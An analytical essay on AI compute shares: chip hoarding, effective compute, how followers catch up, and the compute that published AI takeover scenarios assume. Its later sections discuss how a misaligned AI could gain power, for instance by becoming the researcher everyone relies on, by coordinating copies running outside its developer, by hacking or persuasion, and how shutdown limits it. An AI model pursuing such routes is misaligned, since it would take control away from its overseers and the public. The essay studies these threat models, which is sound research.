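In a hypothetical market, developers serve customers from 10 gigawatts, each bringing in $50 billion a year in revenue. The leader has 3 gigawatts and can rent one more from a rival for $12.5 billion. If it runs the rented chips, it earns $37.5 billion after rent. If it leaves them idle, the supply of AI work falls by a tenth, prices rise, and it earns more on its existing 3 gigawatts. How much more depends on how customers react to higher prices.

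| If prices rise by 10%, customers buy | Price rise from idling 1 GW | Leader's gain from idling it | Leader's gain from running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 5% | −$5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 10% less | 10% | $2.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 2.5% less | 40% | $47.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

Idling chips is better than running them only in the last row. In general, if $\sigma$ is the leader's share of sales and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which purchases fall when prices rise by 1 per cent, idling is better only when $\sigma > \varepsilon$. If a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 10 per cent or more, even a developer with nearly the whole market does better by running its chips. Use of AI has grown enormously as the price of a given quality of answer has fallen, so the first two rows are probably closer to the truth.

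Developers might hoard chips simply because they fear running short. In a document the FTC obtained, a cloud company complained that "a few large customers" were using a disproportionate amount of its scarce chips at steep discounts, and that this was driving "hoarding behavior".

High prices also make hoarding harder to sustain. The more the leader pushes up rents, the more income it gives up by leaving its chips idle. In 2026, SpaceX had chips that two direct competitors wanted, and it chose to rent them out. Sellers also learn that the leader will pay extra to keep chips from its rivals, so they can ask for more next time.

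New supply also weakens exclusion. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a hoard of 10 per cent falls to 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two, so the leader has to keep buying at rising prices to maintain its share. The profits from scarcity also encourage companies to build new fabs. Exclusion therefore works best over a short period, such as the year or so in which a rival needs a cluster to catch up. It would be more durable at a stage of production that expands slowly, like memory or lithography. OpenAI's letters of intent for a large part of the world's memory output show that a developer can try to reserve such a stage at little cost, but the letters are not binding, so they don't prevent rivals from buying that memory.

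American law would do little to stop a leading developer that overpaid for chips to keep them from rivals. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled on a claim that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to drive a rival sawmill out of business. The Court held that the rival had to prove both that the high bids had made Weyerhaeuser sell its products below cost and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover its losses later. A developer that outbid everyone for chips, ran them and sold the results at a profit would probably not be liable under that test, whatever its reasons for buying them.

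## How a compute share becomes a lead in capability

Developers get different amounts of useful work from each chip, so no single percentage of the world's compute is decisive. A developer with half of all chips and ordinary software would only match everyone else combined. One with a tenth of the chips would also match them if its software got nine times as much work from each chip as theirs did.

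### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better algorithms and training data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. The factor by which they reduce it is the developer's efficiency gain. The usual way to combine hardware and software in one measure is to multiply physical compute by this gain, which gives effective compute. If new software halves the compute that a model needs, a developer with 1 million H100e has as much effective compute as a rival with 2 million H100e and the old software.

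Suppose a leader holds a share $s$ of the world's compute and gets $A$ times as much from each chip as everyone else does. Its effective compute is $As$, and the rest of the world's is $1-s$. The two are equal when

$$s = \frac{1}{1+A}.$$

This threshold is 50 per cent when $A$ is 1, 20 per cent when $A$ is 4 and 10 per cent when $A$ is 9.

Output may grow less than proportionally with compute, for example as effective compute to the power $\beta$, where $\beta$ is below 1. The leader still needs the same share to match the rest, because diminishing returns affect both sides equally, but getting well ahead becomes harder. If $\beta$ is one half, the leader needs four times the rest's effective compute to produce twice as much.

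The threshold changes much more if efficiency multiplies output instead of compute. Software that runs the same model with a quarter of the calculations is just like having four times the chips. A model with better judgement about which experiments to run is different, since it makes every result worth more however many chips it uses. In that case the leader matches the rest at

$$s = \frac{1}{1+A^{1/\beta}}.$$

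| Leader's efficiency, $A$ | Share to match the rest, if efficiency multiplies compute | Share to match the rest, if it multiplies output ($\beta$ = ½) | Share to produce twice as much as the rest, if it multiplies compute ($\beta$ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 1% | 31% |

At $A = 4$, the threshold is anywhere from 6 to 50 per cent, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured well.

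All of these formulas also assume that enough weaker models can substitute for stronger ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology on AI research: each chip can do more research work, and fewer tasks require people. The threshold formula covers the first effect. If the leader's models can do some task that its rivals' models can't do at all, extra chips don't help the rivals with that task.

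### A lead in time

People usually describe a lead in software in months. If efficiency grows $g$-fold a year and the leader's software is $T$ years ahead, then

$$A = g^T.$$

Estimates of $g$ vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the cost of running models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and got about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the three and questions what they measure.

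Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds faster progress than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent. Epoch AI, in its February 2026 survey of the evidence, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. That guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. Most published estimates hardly cover this stage. The range is wide partly because developers seldom disclose their training compute.

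The table gives $A$ and the share at which the leader matches everyone else, assuming that efficiency multiplies compute.

| Lead in software | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1, 48% | 1.2, 45% | 1.4, 42% |
| 4 months | 1.4, 41% | 2.2, 32% | 3.7, 21% |
| 12 months | 3, 25% | 10, 9% | 50, 2% |

The two leading developers have nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable was ahead on software engineering. Earlier in the year, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. At that rate, OpenAI's 2-point lead is equivalent to about a month.

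A leader one month ahead of everyone else would need about 45 per cent of the world's compute to match the rest combined, and one four months ahead would need about a third. But a lag in capability is a poor measure of a lag in software, because the leader usually has more chips too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored less than 2 points below GPT-5. Going by Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If software improves tenfold a year, OpenAI could by then have matched GPT-5 with about a third of the original compute. By this measure Moonshot was more efficient, and it lagged because it had less hardware.

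Part of Moonshot's efficiency may come from learning from another developer's model, since a developer that does this doesn't count the compute that went into that model. Either way, putting a four-month capability lag into the formula counts the leader's extra chips twice, once in $s$ and again in $A$.

Unreleased models cause the opposite error, because the public gap understates a developer's lead when it keeps its best model inside the company. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. People usually quote the first lag, which is also the one that belongs in the formula. The second depends on how many chips the follower can get in the meantime.

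### How followers catch up

A developer can be a year ahead in research and still have only a small advantage per chip if its rivals copy each idea within a few months, because the formula uses the time an idea takes to spread.

The lag before followers catch up can be short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. But a follower that learned every detail on the day of release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. At tenfold yearly progress, three months of progress is a factor of 1.8, so the leader's threshold would be 36 per cent even with instant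 copying.

Hiring also spreads ideas, as researchers who leave large developers for smaller ones take what they know with them. But hiring often favours the leader. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which people in the field loosely call distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, transferring its abilities into smaller models from the Qwen family:

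| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of the mathematics score but lost more than half of the science score. Across a broad set of abilities, Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Distillation also can't make a follower's model better than the one it learns from, and the leader can prevent it by keeping its best model private.

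Observers disagree about how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed at most fairly little to the model, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments.

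*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. At sixtyfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in about seven months. That's roughly what happened with GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Because the figure describes followers, using it for $g$ would wrongly imply that a year's lead has the same effect as multiplying the leader's chips by 60.

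Copying an idea helps a small developer less when the idea is useful mainly at large scale. Earlier research estimated that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested the main innovations of those years in small experiments and found that they accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remainder seems to depend on scale. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute.

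A developer with few chips can read about the Transformer as easily as one with many, but gains less from it. When everyone uses a method whose benefits grow with compute, their software is equal, so differences in hardware matter more than before. The evidence for this is thin, since Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were at most a hundred-thousandth the size of the training runs they drew conclusions about.

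### Who the leader has to match

The formula compares the leader with everyone else combined, but the other owners have never pooled their chips. To use them against a leading developer, they would have to give up what the chips now earn and agree on what to do with them.

OpenAI's position in compute at the end of 2025 depends heavily on whom it is compared with. It had about 1.74 million of the 16 million H100e then running.

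| OpenAI against | Their compute | Efficiency OpenAI needed to match them | Lead needed at threefold a year | Lead needed at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million H100e | 0.9 | None | None |
| The other four frontier developers together | 4.4 million | 2.5 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Everyone else | 14.3 million | 8.2 | 23 months | 11 months |

In a race to develop the best model, the leader's compute is usually best compared with the second-largest developer's, rather than with all its rivals' combined. Rivals' research adds up to less than their total compute suggests because much of it overlaps. A coalition would avoid this duplication only if its members shared the methods they compete on.

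The whole world is a better comparison for work in which separate efforts add up, such as defending computer networks or designing and making weapons. Chips that never helped to train a frontier model can run one if their owner gets a copy. A government can also order companies to cooperate, and it would have the strongest reason to do so if one developer looked likely to gain a lead that others couldn't close. A coalition whose members owned the leader's chips wouldn't need to match the leader's output, since they could switch the chips off.

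### Chips for research and chips for customers

A developer's total share of the world's compute is a poor guide to its next model unless one knows how much of that compute goes to research. If a developer has a share $s$ of the world's compute and uses a fraction $f$ of it to serve customers, it has $s(1-f)$ of the world's compute left for research. A developer with 20 per cent of the world's compute that uses 70 per cent of it to serve customers has 6 per cent left for research, the same as a developer with 10 per cent that uses 40 per cent of it to serve customers.

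Anthropic may already have more research compute than OpenAI, though it probably has less compute in total. OpenAI should have 11 to 17 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2026, and Anthropic 10 to 13 per cent. If OpenAI still splits its compute about evenly between research and customers, as it did in 2025, the middle of its range gives it about 7 per cent of the world's compute for research. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on customers in the first half of 2026, and at that split the middle of its range gives it nearly 8 per cent for research. The difference is well within the error of the estimates, and OpenAI's split may have changed since 2025.

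In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leading developer shifts its compute sharply towards research. The share serving customers falls from 28 per cent in 2026 to 13 per cent in late 2027, while the share used for experiments rises from 6 to 35 per cent. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess. A developer that made such a shift would gain research capacity without buying more chips, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it because sales figures and power estimates would stay the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

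### How much research depends on compute

Research compute turns into efficiency at a rate that economists call the returns to research, $r$. Doubling a developer's total research effort to date multiplies its efficiency by $2^r$. If one developer has twice as many chips as another and has done twice as much research, and neither copies the other, the first has $2^{1+r}$ times the effective compute of the second. That is four times as much when $r$ is 1 and about 2.8 times as much when $r$ is one half.

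Epoch AI reports that published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. If $r$ is above 1, AI systems that did all the research could speed up their own improvement without more chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI thinks the estimates make $r$ too low by assuming software progress of only threefold a year. It also thinks they make $r$ too high by crediting researchers with gains that came from scaling up training.

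Research effort is also a mixture of labour and compute, and the two may not replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. For compute $C$ and labour $L$ with equal weights, a standard form for research output is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

A developer might get 100 times as much research labour, perhaps from AI researchers, while its compute for experiments stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, its output would rise about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is one half, output would only double, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero the gain would disappear, because the researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

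Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for frontier AI research from data, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, $\sigma$ is about zero. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute or wages, so the choice between the models depends mostly on how much one thinks large experiments matter.

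There is some evidence that compute for experiments matters a great deal. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy what larger developers have already found. In the scenario AI 2027, the leading developer uses only 6 per cent of its compute to run AIs that do research, because a larger number of them would have too little compute for their experiments.

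However, Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If a developer can keep making progress that way, it may need fewer large experiments. Epoch AI still leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck.

Models from 2026 break the problem into more parts but don't settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate limits, any of which could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiments and covers only when AI labour can replace human labour. In a July report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds a limit that more chips wouldn't remove. Millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results,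 and past some point extra researchers might contribute little.

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

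*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's compute spending was also growing about fourfold a year throughout. That steady growth doesn't explain why progress sped up, but it could have kept a shortage of experiment compute from showing.

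If the speed-up is in software, a lead of the same length matters more. When progress rises from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, a four-month lead multiplies the effect of the leader's chips by 4.6 instead of 2.2. The leader then needs 18 per cent of the world's compute, rather than 32 per cent, to match everyone else combined.

Chinese developers offer the closest test of how a shortage of compute affects capability. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet the lag of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, grew only from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. The lag would probably have grown more if research output depended on compute alone, but these developers could also learn from the leaders' ideas and models, an advantage that a leader short of chips would not have.

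## The compute shares that takeover scenarios assume

Takeover scenarios differ widely in how much compute they give the winner. In Bostrom's, a project can win with a small fraction of the world's resources. In AI 2027 the leading developer has 15 to 20 per cent of the world's chips, and one newer scenario requires the leader to have most of them. A leader whose software is no better than anyone else's needs half of all compute to match everyone else combined, but most of these writers think a leader could win with less. One way to test these scenarios is to halve the leader's share and see whether it still wins.

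### A small project against everyone

The takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on an AI improving quickly, so the project that builds it doesn't need a large part of the world's resources at the start, though Bostrom expects it to be well funded. After what he calls the crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself, it improves faster and faster. If it becomes strongly superintelligent months before any other machine, he thinks it may have enough time to stop the others from catching up.

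Suppose a project's capability doubles repeatedly while everyone else stands still. A project that starts with a share $s$ of the world's capability matches the rest after

$$n = \log_2\frac{1-s}{s}$$

doublings. That is 3.2 doublings for a project that starts with 10 per cent, 4.2 for one with 5 per cent and 6.6 for one with 1 per cent. Halving the share therefore costs about one doubling. If a doubling takes a week, the project loses a week, which hardly matters when its nearest rival is months behind. If a doubling takes a year, the same loss is enough to put the rival in front.

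The economist Robin Hanson thinks this degree of unevenness is implausible. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, each with its own tools. A small project would have to improve thousands of tools faster than the rest of the world, where people are already trying as hard as they can and selling their improvements to one another. If the project kept its improvements secret, it would lose the income it needed to grow. On this view, the project would fail whether it had 5 or 10 per cent of the world's resources.

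Part of this objection is out of date. One general model can now write software, prove theorems and search for security flaws, so a single training run improves many tools at once. The leading projects are also no longer small, since OpenAI should have 11 to 17 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2026. But Hanson's point that everyone else improves too has held up well. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in May.

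### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson works out what it would take for one country to outgrow all the others in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years in recent history, so their relative sizes change slowly. If AI systems and robots did all the work, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, and each doubling would take less time than the last. Davidson describes a country that starts with output $Y_0$ by

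$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $k$ sets the pace. A larger economy goes through the same acceleration sooner. Suppose a country with 60 per cent of world output stops trading with the other 40 per cent, who go on trading among themselves. By the time its output has grown tenfold, theirs has grown 2.5-fold, and its share has risen to 86 per cent.

If the country starts with 30 per cent instead, its share falls to about 7 per cent by the time the rest of the world has grown tenfold. This is the clearest case of a scenario that needs a majority, although of output rather than chips. The country's shares of output and chips would move closer together as AI did more of the work.

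The United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. This works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. His main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. For example, American AI companies would earn a lot by helping German firms build robots in German factories, and much of the new industry would then grow outside the United States. He thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent this.

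In Davidson's scenario for a single company, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying up most of the world's AI compute, and then builds more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years. He later decided that the relevant AI was the far stronger kind that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which makes fast doubling more plausible, but he still calls the whole scenario unlikely.

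Halving the company's compute lowers its share of the world's effective compute much more if its software is no better than its rivals'. In that case, cutting its share of chips from 80 to 40 per cent cuts its share of effective compute by the same amount, and 40 per cent is not a monopoly. If it gets ten times as much from each chip as its rivals do, the same cut lowers its share of effective compute only from 98 to 87 per cent. If its starting capital is halved to $500 billion, it needs one more month of doubling.

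Other companies would also have bargaining power. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson argues that ASML could refuse to work with the leading AI company and wait six months for the second-place company. Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 co-author, replies that the leader could buy ASML or outbid it for its suppliers, but concedes that ASML is probably one of the hardest monopolies to get around.

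### A lead over the second developer

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that no project was likely to get far ahead. He expected several developers to have slightly weaker AIs, already speeding up research and the economy, before anyone had an extremely powerful one. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. In this scenario, the leader's closest rivals are always nearly as good, and a leader that lost half its compute would lose its lead.

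Kokotajlo accepted this picture but still thought there was more than a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a 30-year lead in technology would have been decisive at several points since the Industrial Revolution. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead shrinks to between four months and three years.

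A project can build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret and using everything that others publish, even if it makes fewer discoveries than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo also doubts that spying would speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in the argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead, so leads in time tend to shrink automatically. He still thinks that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years would probably give one company a decisive strategic advantage.

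A simple version of his model gives the size of the lead. Suppose the leader makes a share $s$ of all discoveries and hides them, while everyone else publishes. The others can then use only $1-s$ of what the leader can. If the total stock of ideas keeps doubling, they reach the leader's present position after

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$$

doublings.

| Leader's share of research | Lead in doublings | Lead if ideas double every year | Lead if ideas double every month |
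|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.8 months | 5 days |
| 15% | 0.23 | 2.8 months | 7 days |
| 30% | 0.51 | 6.2 months | 16 days |
| 50% | 1 | 12 months | 1 month |

Halving the leader's share from 30 to 15 per cent cuts its lead by more than half. Kokotajlo had in mind a 30-year lead, which is about one doubling at the historical pace of growth and would require half of all research. In the comments on Davidson's piece, he suggests that 20 years might be enough, which would require 37 per cent of research. His figure of 30 per cent therefore looks a little low, unless the leader starts with an advantage or its lead compounds, as he thinks it might. The comparison is loose because a doubling of ideas isn't the same as a doubling of output.

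The model can at least be checked against today's developers. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025. If that was also its share of their research, and software improved tenfold a year, then software doubled every 3.6 months and the model predicts that OpenAI's lead was less than two months. In September 2026 it was about one month ahead of Anthropic. This is an imperfect test, because neither company keeps everything secret and their scores also depend on how many chips they have.

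Davidson's earlier model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), is about how quickly AI goes from useful to transformative. It estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimates that the transition between the two takes about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

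In a model like this, a developer reaches each milestone when it has enough effective compute, whatever its share of the world's total. If its effective compute grows $g$-fold a year, having half as much delays it by $\ln 2/\ln g$ years. The delay is 3.6 months with tenfold growth from software alone, and about 2.4 months with threefold growth in chips as well. A developer with half the leader's compute would therefore reach every stage of a three-year transition a few months after the leader. That supports Christiano's picture of many projects rising together, unless a lead of a few months is enough to win.

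In AI 2027, the leading developer has 20 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027. With 10 per cent, it would have less than Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and China's national project, which each have between 11 and 16 per cent. Its research would also be slower. The scenario's AIs take about nine months to go from superhuman programmers in March to superintelligence by the end of the year. With half the compute, that would take about 18 months if research speed were proportional to compute, or about 13 if it rose with the square root of compute. The delay of about nine or four months would be longer than the leads the scenario assumes.

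Kokotajlo accepts that compute can overcome a lead. In the same comments he imagines Israel six months ahead in an intelligence explosion with 5 per cent of the world's compute, while the United States has more than ten times as much. He withdraws the example almost at once because he thinks the United States would catch up quickly. Davidson estimates that a six-month gap at that speed is about a millionfold difference in effective compute, so ten times as many chips would directly make up for only one of the six months. The extra chips would have to close the rest of the gap by speeding up American research.

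### Counting AI workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, doesn't need any developer to be ahead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes AI systems that are about as capable as skilled people and asks how many there would be. He takes $10^{30}$ operations to train such a system and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run one copy. The computing that went into training would then run

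$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

of AI work, or about 300 million years. That is 300 million workers for one year each, something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more chips, and he expects their numbers to grow into the billions.

The same calculation gives a different result with 2026 chips. An H100e has a peak speed of about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, enough to run 20 of Karnofsky's workers. Chips seldom get near their peak, so the last column of the table assumes they run at a fifth of it. The training run is hypothetical and uses a fifth of the leader's fleet.

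| Chips, end of 2026 | H100e | AI workers at peak speed | AI workers at a fifth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 1 million | 20 million | 4 million |
| A leading developer | 5 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| A developer half that size | 2.5 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| The whole world | 39 million | 770 million | 150 million |

If the training run lasted three months, its chips could do about 5 million worker-years of work in the same time, a sixtieth of Karnofsky's figure. His figure is larger because his training run used about three times as much compute as the leader's entire fleet could supply in a year at full speed. However, AI workers could work 168 hours a week, so a leading developer's 20 million would put in the hours of more than 80 million people with full-time jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the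 resources used to train a model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, consistent with the higher column.

Even at a fifth of peak speed, the world's chips should be able to run Karnofsky's 300 million workers during 2027, if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. More efficient software would make this possible sooner. But the chips would belong to many companies, and his argument depends on AIs from different developers coordinating. He says the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. If he is right, halving one developer's share would make no difference, because the chips would run another developer's AIs. If only copies of the same model worked together, the leader would have 20 million and a developer half its size would have 10 million, far fewer than the billions he has in mind.

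In AI 2027, the leading developer gets a more dramatic result from far fewer chips. The summary has it running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, on 6 per cent of its compute. The 6 per cent is right, since the developer has about 15 million H100e and 6 per cent of that is 0.9 million, which Dean rounds to a million. But his detailed table for the same quarter has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, each copy produces some 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed. Together they produce less than 200 million words a second, while the summary's million copies would produce 500 million.

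The lower figure is more consistent with what the chips can do. Dean assumes that the model takes as much compute to run as 2 trillion parameters, and each parameter takes about two operations per token. The table's copies would therefore need about $10^{21}$ operations a second, half of what a million H100e can do at their 8-bit peak. The summary's copies would need about a third more than that peak, so they would fit only if the chips ran 4-bit numbers about twice as fast and were used at a very high rate. The lower figure is still equivalent to about 19 million workers at human speed, close to the 20 million that Karnofsky's assumptions give for the same chips.

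### The developer's share and the AI's share

If an AI took over against its developer's wishes, the relevant compute would be the amount the AI could direct, which could be much less than the developer has. AI 2027's forecast for the last quarter of 2027 can be used to compare the two amounts. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the leader's average of 15 million H100e is 15 per cent of the world's compute.

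| Use of the leader's chips | Share of the leader's compute | Share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 6% | 0.9% |
| Experiments | 35% | 5.3% |
| Generating training data | 22% | 3.3% |
| Training runs | 20% | 3.0% |
| Serving customers | 13% | 2.0% |
| Monitoring AIs | 4% | 0.6% |

The AI systems doing the research run on less than 1 per cent of the world's compute. If the developer's staff let them choose the experiments and training data, they would influence about 63 per cent of the developer's chips, or 9 to 10 per cent of the world's. The staff could take back that influence by deciding for themselves what to run. A misaligned AI would gain most from becoming the researcher that everybody relies on, because it would then influence ten times as many chips as it runs on.

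Copies of a model that serve customers can run on chips the developer doesn't control. At the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e served customers. Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI's models might have added up to a quarter of OpenAI's total, or about 0.4 million H100e. OpenAI's models might therefore have been serving customers on 1.3 million H100e, about a third of it under Microsoft's control. Copies of an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi could easily run on more compute than Moonshot has.

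A model doesn't control every chip it runs on. A copy answering a customer's questions uses the chip for that task, and the customer or the cloud company can stop it. The copies would amount to one large force only if they shared a goal and could act on it together, and halving the developer's own compute would do little to reduce the number running outside the company. The developer's share can therefore overstate the compute an AI could use in a takeover if the danger comes from copies inside the company, and understate it if the danger comes from copies outside.

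### Hacking, persuasion and weapons

Karnofsky lists other routes to power that Bostrom described, including hacking computer systems, manipulating people and designing new weapons. These depend more on whether the AI is good enough than on its share of compute. Running a million copies won't help a model that can't find a way into a well-defended network. With a model capable of finding one, halving the number of copies mostly makes the search take longer. The defenders' compute also matters, since they can use AI to find and repair the same flaws first.

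Persuasion could turn a small share of compute into a large one. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AIs have taken over the company. A developer with 11 per cent of the world's compute could then direct the other American developers' chips too, for a total of 38 per cent or more. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war, though he doubts that a company could.

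An AI might design a weapon using a small part of one developer's chips, but somebody still has to build and test it, and more compute does little to speed up a factory or a laboratory. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests treating control of half the world's output as an upper limit on what a takeover needs, since an AI that had it could probably win by ordinary military force. The lower limit is much harder to estimate, because there is no precedent for taking over the world by persuasion or hacking.

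People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts it would stop a large population of them. Shutdown matters more for an AI whose developer rents its chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because the chips' owners could cut off the AI even if it had taken control of the developer.
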